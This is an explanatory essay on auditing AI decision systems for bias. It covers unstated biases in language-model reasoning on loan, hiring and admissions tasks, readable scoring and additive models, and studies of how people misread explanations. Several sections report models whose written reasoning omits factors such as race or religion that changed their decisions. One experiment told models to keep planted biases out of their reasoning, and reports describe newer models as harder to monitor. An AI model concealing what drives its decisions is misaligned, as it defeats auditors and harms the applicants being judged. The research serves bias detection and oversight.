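An auditor who can't inspect a model's activations may still be able to read its stated reasoning. This reasoning is a tempting audit record because it is in plain language and can accompany every decision. With little effort, an auditor can search the reasoning behind a million loan decisions for words such as "religion" or "neighbourhood".

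### An output, not a log

A language model writes its reasoning one token at a time, using the same network that produces the answer. A software log records each operation as it happens, but nothing in this process copies the network's calculations into the text. When a model screens a CV, each new token depends on the CV and on everything the model has written so far. A candidate's name can therefore affect the answer directly, or by changing which strengths and weaknesses the reasoning mentions, even if the name never appears in the text.

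A model's answer may still depend on the steps it writes out. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested how many of those steps were necessary to the answer. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% were. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers), 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks. But even a necessary step can omit an influence on the decision. A model may need the sentence "the debts are too high" to reach a refusal, and may have produced that sentence because of the applicant's religion. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes the evidence for such omissions as "by now extensive".

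### An automated test for unstated biases

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated test for factors that shift a model's decisions but that the model rarely gives as reasons. The test needs only black-box access, as long as the model's output includes its reasoning.

The software first sorts the inputs, such as loan applications, into ten clusters of similar texts and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, but not the decisions on them, and proposes concepts that might affect a decision. This model also writes instructions for adding each concept to an application, removing it, and recognising when the audited model's reasoning cites it. To save money, the software drops any concept that the audited model cites in its reasoning on more than 30% of the original applications.

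Another language model then writes two versions of each application, which are meant to differ only in the concept. The audited model decides on both. Pairs with the same decision say nothing about the concept's influence, so the analysis uses only the flipped pairs, those with different decisions. If the concept has no effect, flips should be about equally common in each direction. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from this:

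$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_+ - n_-)^2}{n_+ + n_-}$$

Here $n_+$ is the number of pairs in which the model approves only the version with the concept, and $n_-$ is the number in which it approves only the other version.

The researchers typically tested 30 to 190 concepts per model. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 100 concepts with no effect would produce about five false alarms. The software therefore divides the 5% by the number of concepts (the Bonferroni correction), so the threshold for each of 100 concepts is 0.05%. It tests the applications in growing batches and stops testing a concept early if the evidence for it is strong or unlikely to become strong, which cuts the cost by about a third.

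At each stage, another language model reads the reasoning for the flipped pairs. The software drops the concept if it appears as a reason in more than 30% of those pairs. Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing the concept, but calling the fact irrelevant does.

### One sentence about religion

Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than for otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. In one pair of applications that differed only by a sentence about religious affiliation, the model's reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. The reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where changing the applicant's religion changed the decision.

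The test used 2,500 applications, so 3.7 points is about 93 extra approvals. Arcuschin and colleagues put the probability of getting such a result by chance at less than one in a million. These figures would fit 224 flips in one direction and 131 in the other, since $(224-131)^2/355$ is about 24.

Those counts also show a weakness in the 12.4% figure. The researchers took one randomly sampled answer per version, so some pairs would flip even if both versions were the same. If chance caused 131 flips in each direction, religion would account for only the other 93. The 44 or so cases that cite religion could all be among those 93, which would make the citation rate nearly half, above the 30% cutoff. This is the extreme case, but it is consistent with the published rate.

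The result on ethnicity is more secure. The same model favoured minority applicants by 6.0 points and cited ethnicity in 1.7% of flipped cases. The same calculation gives a rate of at most about 3%. In one of these cases, the applicant was a janitor who reported an income of 156,564 dollars. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model reasoned that the income was too high for a janitor and raised possible fraud. When it described him as African American, the model called the income strong and approved the loan.

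### What the test found

Arcuschin and colleagues applied the test to seven models from 2025 on three tasks. The hiring task used 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions from Karvonen and Marks's study. The other two used 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The table shows how many models had an unstated bias and the size of the effect in percentage points. A dash means the test detected no unstated bias.

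| Favoured | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 |
| Racial or ethnic minorities | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |
| Minority religions | – | 1 model, 3.7 | – |
| Spanish speakers | 1 model, 4.0 | – | – |
| Proficient English | – | 3 models, 2.1–4.8 | – |
| Formal writing | – | 2 models, 3.3–4.4 | – |

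Karvonen and Marks had already found the gender and race effects in hiring by choosing to test those attributes. The effects of Spanish, English proficiency and formal writing were new. The job descriptions didn't ask for Spanish, and a follow-up test suggested that the effect of Spanish was partly about ethnicity or culture, not just knowing another language.

The direction of the gender and race effects is consistent with the findings of a larger hiring audit. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) sent 24,024 paired applications to each of 14 models and found that the direction of bias had reversed across model generations. Only one model favoured white-sounding names, and it also favoured male names.

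Arcuschin and colleagues checked the test by planting biases in one model through its instructions. In half of the 80 cases, they also told the model to keep the bias out of its reasoning. The test found 34 of these 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 that the model stated openly.

### What the test can miss or misread

The test comes closer to discovery than one in which the auditor names every concept, but it covers only the concepts a language model generates from 30 inputs. If none of the 30 mentions a career break, for example, the software may never test that concept. An auditor can add concepts by hand.

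Edits can also change more than intended. A quality check by another language model removed 42% of the proposed concepts for this reason, but some faulty edits probably remained. The religion test, for instance, gave a Hindu affiliation to an applicant called Miguel Garcia. An unlikely combination of name and religion can affect a decision in ways that religion alone would not.

The filter can also hide a bias in a model that often mentions race. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, cited one race-related concept in 67.5% of its reasoning on the original inputs, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. The test found no unstated biases in Grok on the admissions task, largely because the filter had removed 87% of the concepts. Grok's reasoning sometimes included statements that demographic facts were "irrelevant to financial underwriting", which the filter could count as citing those facts. But a fact described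 as irrelevant may still have influenced the decision. An auditor looking for all biases, stated or not, should run the paired test without the filter.

Finally, the test measures whether a factor influences decisions, not whether that influence is unfair. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions and leave it to others to judge whether a shift is wrong. For example, a preference for formal writing may be harmless in one job but a proxy for class or nationality in another.

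### Biased reasoning and biased answers

An auditor might check whether a model's reasoning is itself prejudiced, instead of looking for factors missing from it. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how well prejudiced reasoning predicts biased answers. They gave five openly available models questions from BBQ, a benchmark that covers 11 kinds of bias, including race, religion and age. Some questions lack the information needed to answer them. For example, two people of different races visit a restaurant that then blows up, and the question asks who did it. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and naming the person who fits a stereotype counts as biased.

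In most cases, the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6. Even at 0.6, one measure accounts for only 36% of the variation in the other. Measurement error may explain part of the mismatch, because another language model judged which reasoning was biased, and its mistakes would tend to lower the correlation. The correlation also doesn't show whether an auditor who reads only the reasoning would more often miss biased answers or wrongly flag fair ones.

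In the same study, all five models gave less biased answers when the researchers put unbiased reasoning into the prompt, and more biased answers when they put in biased reasoning. Asking the models to write their own reasoning made some more biased and others less. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) also found, in hiring tests on 18 models, that asking for a rationale didn't reliably reduce bias. An employer who requires a model to give written reasons therefore can't assume that its decisions will be fairer.

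### Which influences models acknowledge

Whether a model acknowledges an influence on its answer depends heavily on the kind of influence. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) studied models that answer questions about images. One task was to tell water birds from land birds in pictures where the background was sometimes misleading. Another was to say whether a celebrity was blond, which is more common among women in that dataset. All the models acknowledged using the background at significant rates. Many mentioned gender in their reasoning, but none acknowledged using it to judge hair colour.

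Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention an influence when relying on it seems reasonable. If so, a model's stated reasoning is least informative about the influences that matter most in a bias audit. Few people, for example, would accept race as a reason for refusing a loan.

A later study complicates this explanation. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, the models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. Using a stolen answer key is hardly more reasonable than sticking to an earlier answer. The hints were stated explicitly in the prompt, so acknowledgement rates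 could be quite different for subtler cues, such as a name on a CV.

Rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and depended on how the reasoning was judged. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rate was 68.3% according to one automated judge and 98.9% by another method. An auditor also needs the full reasoning, not just the final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Some companies show users only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit the sentence that mentions the hint.

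### The case for reading the reasoning anyway

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) accepts that monitoring a model's reasoning misses some misbehaviour, but points out that every known method of oversight does. It recommends using such monitoring alongside other methods, and the evidence on bias supports this recommendation. In Young's study, most models acknowledged most of the hints that changed their answers. In Arcuschin and colleagues' admissions task, Grok's reasoning described a candidate's presumed race as a point in her favour because it "adds diversity value", which an auditor could find with a text search.

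If a model's stated reasoning mentions race, that is a good reason to run a paired test, which can show whether race changes the decision and how often. Reading the reasoning can reveal some biases, but it can't rule bias out, so finding no mention of race is much weaker evidence. Every model that Arcuschin and colleagues tested had at least one unstated bias, and in the clinical experiments described earlier, strengthening a race feature changed many answers while none of the stated reasons mentioned race.

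### Do newer models state more?

Evidence is mixed on whether newer models and models trained to reason are more likely to acknowledge what influenced their decisions. In Young's study, the acknowledgement rate rose from 74.8% in DeepSeek-R1 to 89.9% in the later DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and from 56.3% in QwQ-32B to 68.3% in Qwen3.5-27B. Both rates also rose under the study's second judging method. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that models trained to reason through reinforcement learning acknowledged far more cues than other models did. But on the loan task, Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of unstated biases in QwQ-32B as in a similar model without such training.

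Late-2026 reports on the most advanced models, however, suggest that written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. It predicts that reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models improve. The blog post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for its Astra model, which reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make models easier to monitor are weakening.

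These reports mainly concern misbehaviour, such as an AI agent causing harm while it works on a task. They are only indirect evidence about the influence of race or sex on a hiring decision, where a model may not be trying to conceal anything. But a model that needs fewer written steps to reach a decision has fewer places where an influence might appear, so an auditor shouldn't assume that acknowledgement rates measured on 2025 models still hold.

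## Models simple enough to read directly

A language model's stated reasoning may leave out whatever drove a decision. Models simple enough to read in full avoid this problem.

### Points, rules and trees

A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. People get one point for having at least two prior arrests and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and lose one for being 40 or older. Two further items about prior arrests add a point each.

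| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, and no points from the other items, scores 2. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0.

An algorithm chose these points from data. It looks for whole numbers $b_j$ between −10 and 10 that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Big(1+\exp\big(-y_i\textstyle\sum_j b_j x_{ij}\big)\Big)+\lambda\sum_j 1_{[b_j\neq 0]}$$

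where $y_i$ is 1 for people who were arrested and −1 for the rest. The first term is the prediction error. The second charges $\lambda$ for every item with a non-zero score, which keeps the list short.

A rule list is simpler still. One of Rudin's examples predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. An auditor can see at once that the model uses sex, because it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a woman of the same age and record. A decision tree arranges such conditions in branches, and people can read it only if it is small. The trees that Yadav and colleagues audited, with up to 1,158 nodes, are far too large to read.

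### One curve per input

A generalised additive model replaces fixed points with a curve for each input:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, such as the probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a starting level and $f_j$ is the curve for input $j$. The function $g$ converts the outcome to a scale on which the curves can be added, usually log odds for a probability. To work out a prediction on that scale, an auditor reads the height of each curve at the person's value and adds the heights to $\beta_0$.

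In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) built such a model for patients with pneumonia. The starting level is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being under 50 lowers the total by about 0.25, and being over 85 raises it by about 0.35. If the patient's other curves add up to zero, the risk is 8% for a patient under 50 and 14% for one over 85.

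The software computes its predictions from these curves, so they are a faithful explanation of the model by construction. If the curve for sex is 0.6 higher for men than for women, the auditor knows, without sending any queries, that changing an applicant's recorded sex from female to male raises the log odds by 0.6.

The curves also divide a gap in average scores between groups $a$ and $b$ exactly among the inputs:

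$$E[s \mid a] - E[s \mid b] = \sum_j \big(E[f_j(x_j) \mid a] - E[f_j(x_j) \mid b]\big)$$

where $s$ is the total score. If the gap is 0.5 and the average height of the postcode curve differs by 0.4, postcode accounts for four-fifths of it.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an additive model that fits a straight line for each feature.

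The team also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's summary of a later talk, the researchers took this rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Patients with asthma usually went straight into hospital, often into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Because the pattern was real, good results on test data did not reveal the danger of using the rule to decide whom to admit. A hospital that did so would have sent home patients with asthma, whose lower death rate depended on hospital care.

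The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining without the asthma input, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually intensive care. The team therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but had a single weight for it that they could change by hand.

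Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on data from the same project, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. They describe two ways to repair the model. An expert can delete the asthma term, which hardly affects the average prediction because each curve averages zero over the training patients. But this treats asthma as irrelevant, which the doctors would dispute. The expert can instead redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk, but the data can't show by how much, because they contain little about how patients with asthma fare without intensive care.

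The model also contained patterns that researchers had missed in the original project. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. The heart rate curve had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0, meaning the rate was normal or nobody had measured it.

Anyone might question the asthma rule, but doctors had to explain it, and a reader without medical training could easily overlook the chest pain curve. Whether such a pattern is an error also depends on how people use the model. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. The curve is the same for both uses. Similarly, an auditor could read the hospital cost model's single weight and still not know that its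 label was wrong.

### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of black boxes with post hoc explanations. An explanation that matched a black box everywhere could replace it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. For example, an explanation that agrees with the black box for 90% of people is wrong about it for the other 10%.

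An explanation can also predict a model's decisions well while using different inputs from the model. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The formula included race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, both correlated with race, in a way that a linear formula can't capture.

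Complex models that need many inputs are also more exposed to typing errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 items of information, and if each has a 1% chance of a typing error, 73% of forms would contain at least one. Yet the three-rule list above is about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

The argument that explanations must be wrong applies to methods that imitate a model, such as LIME, but not to counterfactual tests, which give true but incomplete information about the model.

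Rudin suggests banning black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require developers to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The effect of either rule depends on how often readable models are about as accurate as black-box models.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for tabular data, which are arranged in rows and columns. A finite dataset usually allows many models that are almost equally accurate, and a large and varied set of them probably includes a readable one. In FICO's 2018 credit-scoring competition, readable models did as well as black boxes.

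Other comparisons from that period mostly agree. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) tested additive models on ten datasets. The best had an average AUC of 0.866, the same as boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. But on one set of intensive-care records, a random forest (another combination of trees) reached 0.860, while no additive model exceeded 0.835. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) also found strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and readability. Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that none was consistently best at predicting yes-or-no outcomes, so a developer should try several before concluding that readability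 reduces accuracy.

The competition has since become stronger with tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables. They make predictions for a new table after seeing some of its labelled rows. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the ranking from TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. The ranking uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A lead of 400 points means an expected win on 91% of datasets (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was, on average, than that of the method in the row.

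| Method | Rating | Best method's error lower by |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,336 | 18% |
| Explainable boosting machine (additive) | 1,220 | 21% |
| Random forest | 1,138 | 23% |
| Linear model | 949 | 35% |

The additive model beats the random forest and isn't far behind boosted trees, which supports Rudin's claim when the comparison is with models from 2018. But the ratings imply that Kumo-Tabular would beat the additive model on about 99% of datasets, so the claim that readable models are usually just as accurate is much harder to defend in 2026. The loss in accuracy still varies by task, so a lender has to measure it on its own data. The new networks may also help people build readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that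 estimates all the curves of an additive model in one step.

Another response is to keep the black box and explain it. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. The paper turns explanations into predictors and finds that they are only slightly less accurate than the black box. But a loss that is small on average can still be large for a particular group, and Balagopalan and colleagues found that some explanations were much less faithful for some groups than for others.

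Readable models are much harder to build for images and text. Rudin's example for images is a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a sparrow, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the network it was built from. An auditor can read the final sum, but the network also learns how to measure similarity, and this measure is still hard to read. For text, the most accurate models are language models, which are far too large to read.

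### Equally accurate models that disagree

The abundance of good models that Rudin relies on also creates a problem for auditors. Researchers call it the Rashomon effect, and the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\}$$

where $F$ is the class of models under consideration, $L$ is the error and $f^*$ is the most accurate model in the class. Two models in this set can rely on different inputs.

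Chang and colleagues fitted several additive models to records of 6,172 defendants whom COMPAS had scored, and found that the models disagreed about race. One had a flat curve for race and another had a strong race effect, but their AUCs were 0.745 and 0.743, a difference well within the margin of error. The first model was sparse because its training method favoured the few strongest inputs. Chang and colleagues warn that such a model can absorb racial bias through inputs correlated with race, such as postcode, and so appear unbiased.

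The flat curve correctly describes its model, which hardly uses race directly, but it is not evidence that the data are free of bias or that the groups fare equally. People looking for bias in data should therefore prefer models that spread their weight over many inputs, as Chang and colleagues recommend. This conflicts with the usual preference for sparse models, which can also lose more accuracy on small groups. On census data, the sparse model's error was 5% higher than a comparable dense model's overall, but 19% higher for the smallest racial group.

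The type of curve also affects which flaws in the data are visible. In intensive-care data, the predicted risk of death dropped sharply where a measure of blood oxygen equalled 332. Missing measurements had been filled in with this value, the average, and the patients without measurements were mostly healthier. Curves built from small trees showed the drop, while smooth curves blurred it.

Small decision trees that perform about equally well can also differ in which inputs they rank as important. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranked inputs by importance in the single best tree and across at least 10,000 trees that were nearly as good. The rank correlation between the two was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset but −0.22 on one called "bank". Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised the correlation on "bank" to 0.64.

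In an audit of one deployed model, equally accurate alternatives matter mainly when the developer defends its choice of model. If one of them relies less on postcode, the developer can't justify heavy reliance on postcode as necessary for accuracy. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) plots the importance of each input in every model in a set of similarly accurate models, which shows how much choice the developer had.

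### Reading correlated inputs together

Suppose everyone in group 1 lives in district 1 and everyone in group 0 lives in district 0. One model adds 2 points for district 1, another adds 2 for group 1, and a third adds 1 for each. All three give every real applicant the same score, but the curve for group rises by 0, 2 and 1 points respectively. They therefore fit the data equally well, and the training method determines which one is produced. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) studies a training penalty that discourages this kind of overlap between curves, known as concurvity.

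Interactions add a further ambiguity. Caruana and colleagues' model has ten terms that each depend on two inputs, displayed as heat maps. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) notes that a model with such terms can often be split into parts in many ways. For example, a model might add 4 points for anyone in both group 1 and district 1. The heat map could show all 4 points, leaving the curve for group flat. Alternatively, the curves could show 2 points for group 1 and 2 for district 1, with the heat map subtracting 2 from anyone in only one of them. An auditor who looked only at the curve for group would conclude from the first version that group has no effect and from the second that it adds 2 points, although the model is the same.

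Adding up all the terms that involve group or its proxies is safer. In the first example, the total difference between the groups is 2 points in all three models. But proxies are harder to find in larger models. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which a doctor could check in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000. An auditor can find its curve for sex immediately, but is unlikely to search thousands of others for proxies.

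## What people conclude from explanations

People can draw the wrong conclusion from an explanation even when it is accurate and easy to read. Researchers test this by showing people a model's predictions, giving a randomly chosen group explanations as well, and comparing the two groups' decisions.

### Heat maps of a biased model

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in the medical journal *JAMA*. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause of each patient's condition. They assessed two patients without help and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the team had deliberately biased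 the model. One biased model, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas of the X-ray that the model used most. For the biased model, the maps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as bones whose low density reveals a patient's age. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

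| Predictions from | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2 points. The true effect could be zero or could offset well over half of the harm. The experiment gives hospitals no reason to rely on heat maps as a safeguard, though it doesn't prove that they are useless.

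The fault in the biased models was meant to be easy to see, and Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the team had expected clinicians to notice it and disregard the predictions. The heat maps already highlighted the wrong parts of the image, so more faithful ones would not have helped. But the study measured clinicians' diagnoses, not their opinions of the model, so some may have found a heat map odd and still let the prediction influence them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites earlier evidence of clinicians who said they were sceptical of a model's advice but followed it anyway.

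Heat maps may add little even when the model is good. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The second increase was not statistically significant.

### Bias that readers can see

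People do better when an explanation names the protected attribute. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 people, most with little or no experience of machine learning, explanations of a loan model that favoured men. In one of the seven scenarios, a man and a woman who were identical except for sex received different recommendations.

In the first part of the study, six groups saw the same seven scenarios with different displays. Ceteris-paribus profiles are the individual conditional expectation lines described earlier, drawn for one applicant. The ELI5 tool lists each input's contribution in a coloured table. Higher scores mean better understanding of the model, more perceived bias and more trust.

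| Display | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, which was the right response in this case. The correlation was weak (−0.28), and understanding no longer predicted trust once the researchers controlled for perceived bias, so perceived bias seems to explain the link.

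Follow-up experiments changed one thing at a time. Participants trusted a fairer version of the model more, by 0.44 standard deviations, so the explanations helped people tell a better model from a worse one. But displaying the explanations in a way that made the bias less noticeable also raised trust, by 0.19 standard deviations, although the model was just as biased. A company can therefore influence how fair its model appears by changing how it displays the explanations, without changing any numbers.

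Readers are also poor judges of whether they have understood an explanation. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, the correlation between people's perceived and actual understanding of the model was only 0.33. Similarly, in the hate-speech study described earlier, the explanations that annotators found easiest to interpret were poor indicators of measured bias.

### When the protected attribute is missing

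All of Kaufman and colleagues' displays could show sex as an input. An explanation that doesn't mention a protected attribute can make an unfair model look fair. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people without special expertise to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same recommendations from a model. Six were wrong, all in line with stereotypes. The model classified three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

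The researchers had trained two models that agreed on all 14 biographies. One used words relevant to the task, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", while the other used words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "dance". One group of participants saw the first model's most important words highlighted by LIME, another saw the second model's, and a third saw no highlighting.

Participants gave the model an average fairness rating of 3.53 out of 5 when task-relevant words were highlighted and 2.54 when gendered words were. These ratings affected how often they overrode the model's recommendations. Participants who thought the model least fair overrode 52% of them, compared with 31% among those who thought it fairest. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that overrides were 4.5 percentage points more common with gendered than with task-relevant highlighting.

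But the extra overrides did not improve accuracy, because people rejected more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones. Accuracy was 59.5% without highlighting, 56.9% with task-relevant words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Accepting every recommendation would have given 57%.

The highlighting did change whom participants misjudged. Without it, they mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of the men. Gendered highlighting halved this gap, from 19.3 to 9.7 points, because participants misjudged more men and fewer women. That is an improvement by the standard of equal error rates, but participants were no better at recognising the model's mistakes. Task-relevant highlighting widened the gap because participants relied more on the model that looked neutral, and so repeated more of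 its stereotyped errors.

A developer could exploit this by replacing gendered words with neutral ones that lead to the same decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues connect the result to the mistaken idea of fairness through unawareness, which an explanation encourages when it lists only inputs that seem acceptable.

Proxies have the same effect. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, showed 350 people loan applications with predictions from a model that favoured men. In each set of ten applications, the model predicted that three of the five men but only two of the five women would repay on time. Some participants saw a model that used gender directly. Others were not shown the applicant's gender and saw a model that used the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college.

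Explanations helped participants notice the unfairness when the model used gender, but not when it used university. In both cases, participants who saw explanations approved fewer women than those who saw only the predictions. Even participants who recognised the bias went along with it more often. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped participants rationalise the model's predictions.

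Accuracy also rose with explanations. The researchers had built a link between gender and late repayment into the data to imitate biased historical records, so following the model more closely increased both accuracy and the gap between men and women. The higher accuracy might have reassured anyone testing the system, despite the wider gap.

### Trust without understanding

Professional training doesn't prevent people from trusting explanations too much. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined an income model with either SHAP plots or the curves of an additive model. The researchers had planted several faults in the data. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the dataset's average, which produced a sharp rise in predicted income at that age.

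Only four of the 11 questioned the spike. One participant who saw it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Three noticed that the data included education twice, which splits its importance between two inputs and makes each look less important. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems they were tested on but rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

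Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw plots in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but the study found no significant difference in how ready the two groups thought it was for use. Across both groups, about two-thirds rated the model as ready to some degree. Participants read additive-model plots more accurately than SHAP plots and were more sceptical of the rearranged ones, which is an argument for readable models. But few could correctly describe what the plots showed, even with access to a tutorial.

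Language models can write explanations that are more persuasive than a plot. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether a language model's answers were correct. The experiment measured false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = P(\text{answer is wrong} \mid \text{reader judges it correct})$$

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a reader accepts 80 answers and 20 of them are wrong, false trust is 25%. In one experiment, people accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was lowest when the explanation gave both the strengths and the weaknesses of an answer. The experiment had only 25 people per condition, which is too few for precise estimates.

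In another experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that a language model's explanations made people more accurate on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw the model's explanation answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its answer. When the model was wrong, the share of people who recovered from its error rose from 27.5% to 47.5% with the explanation.

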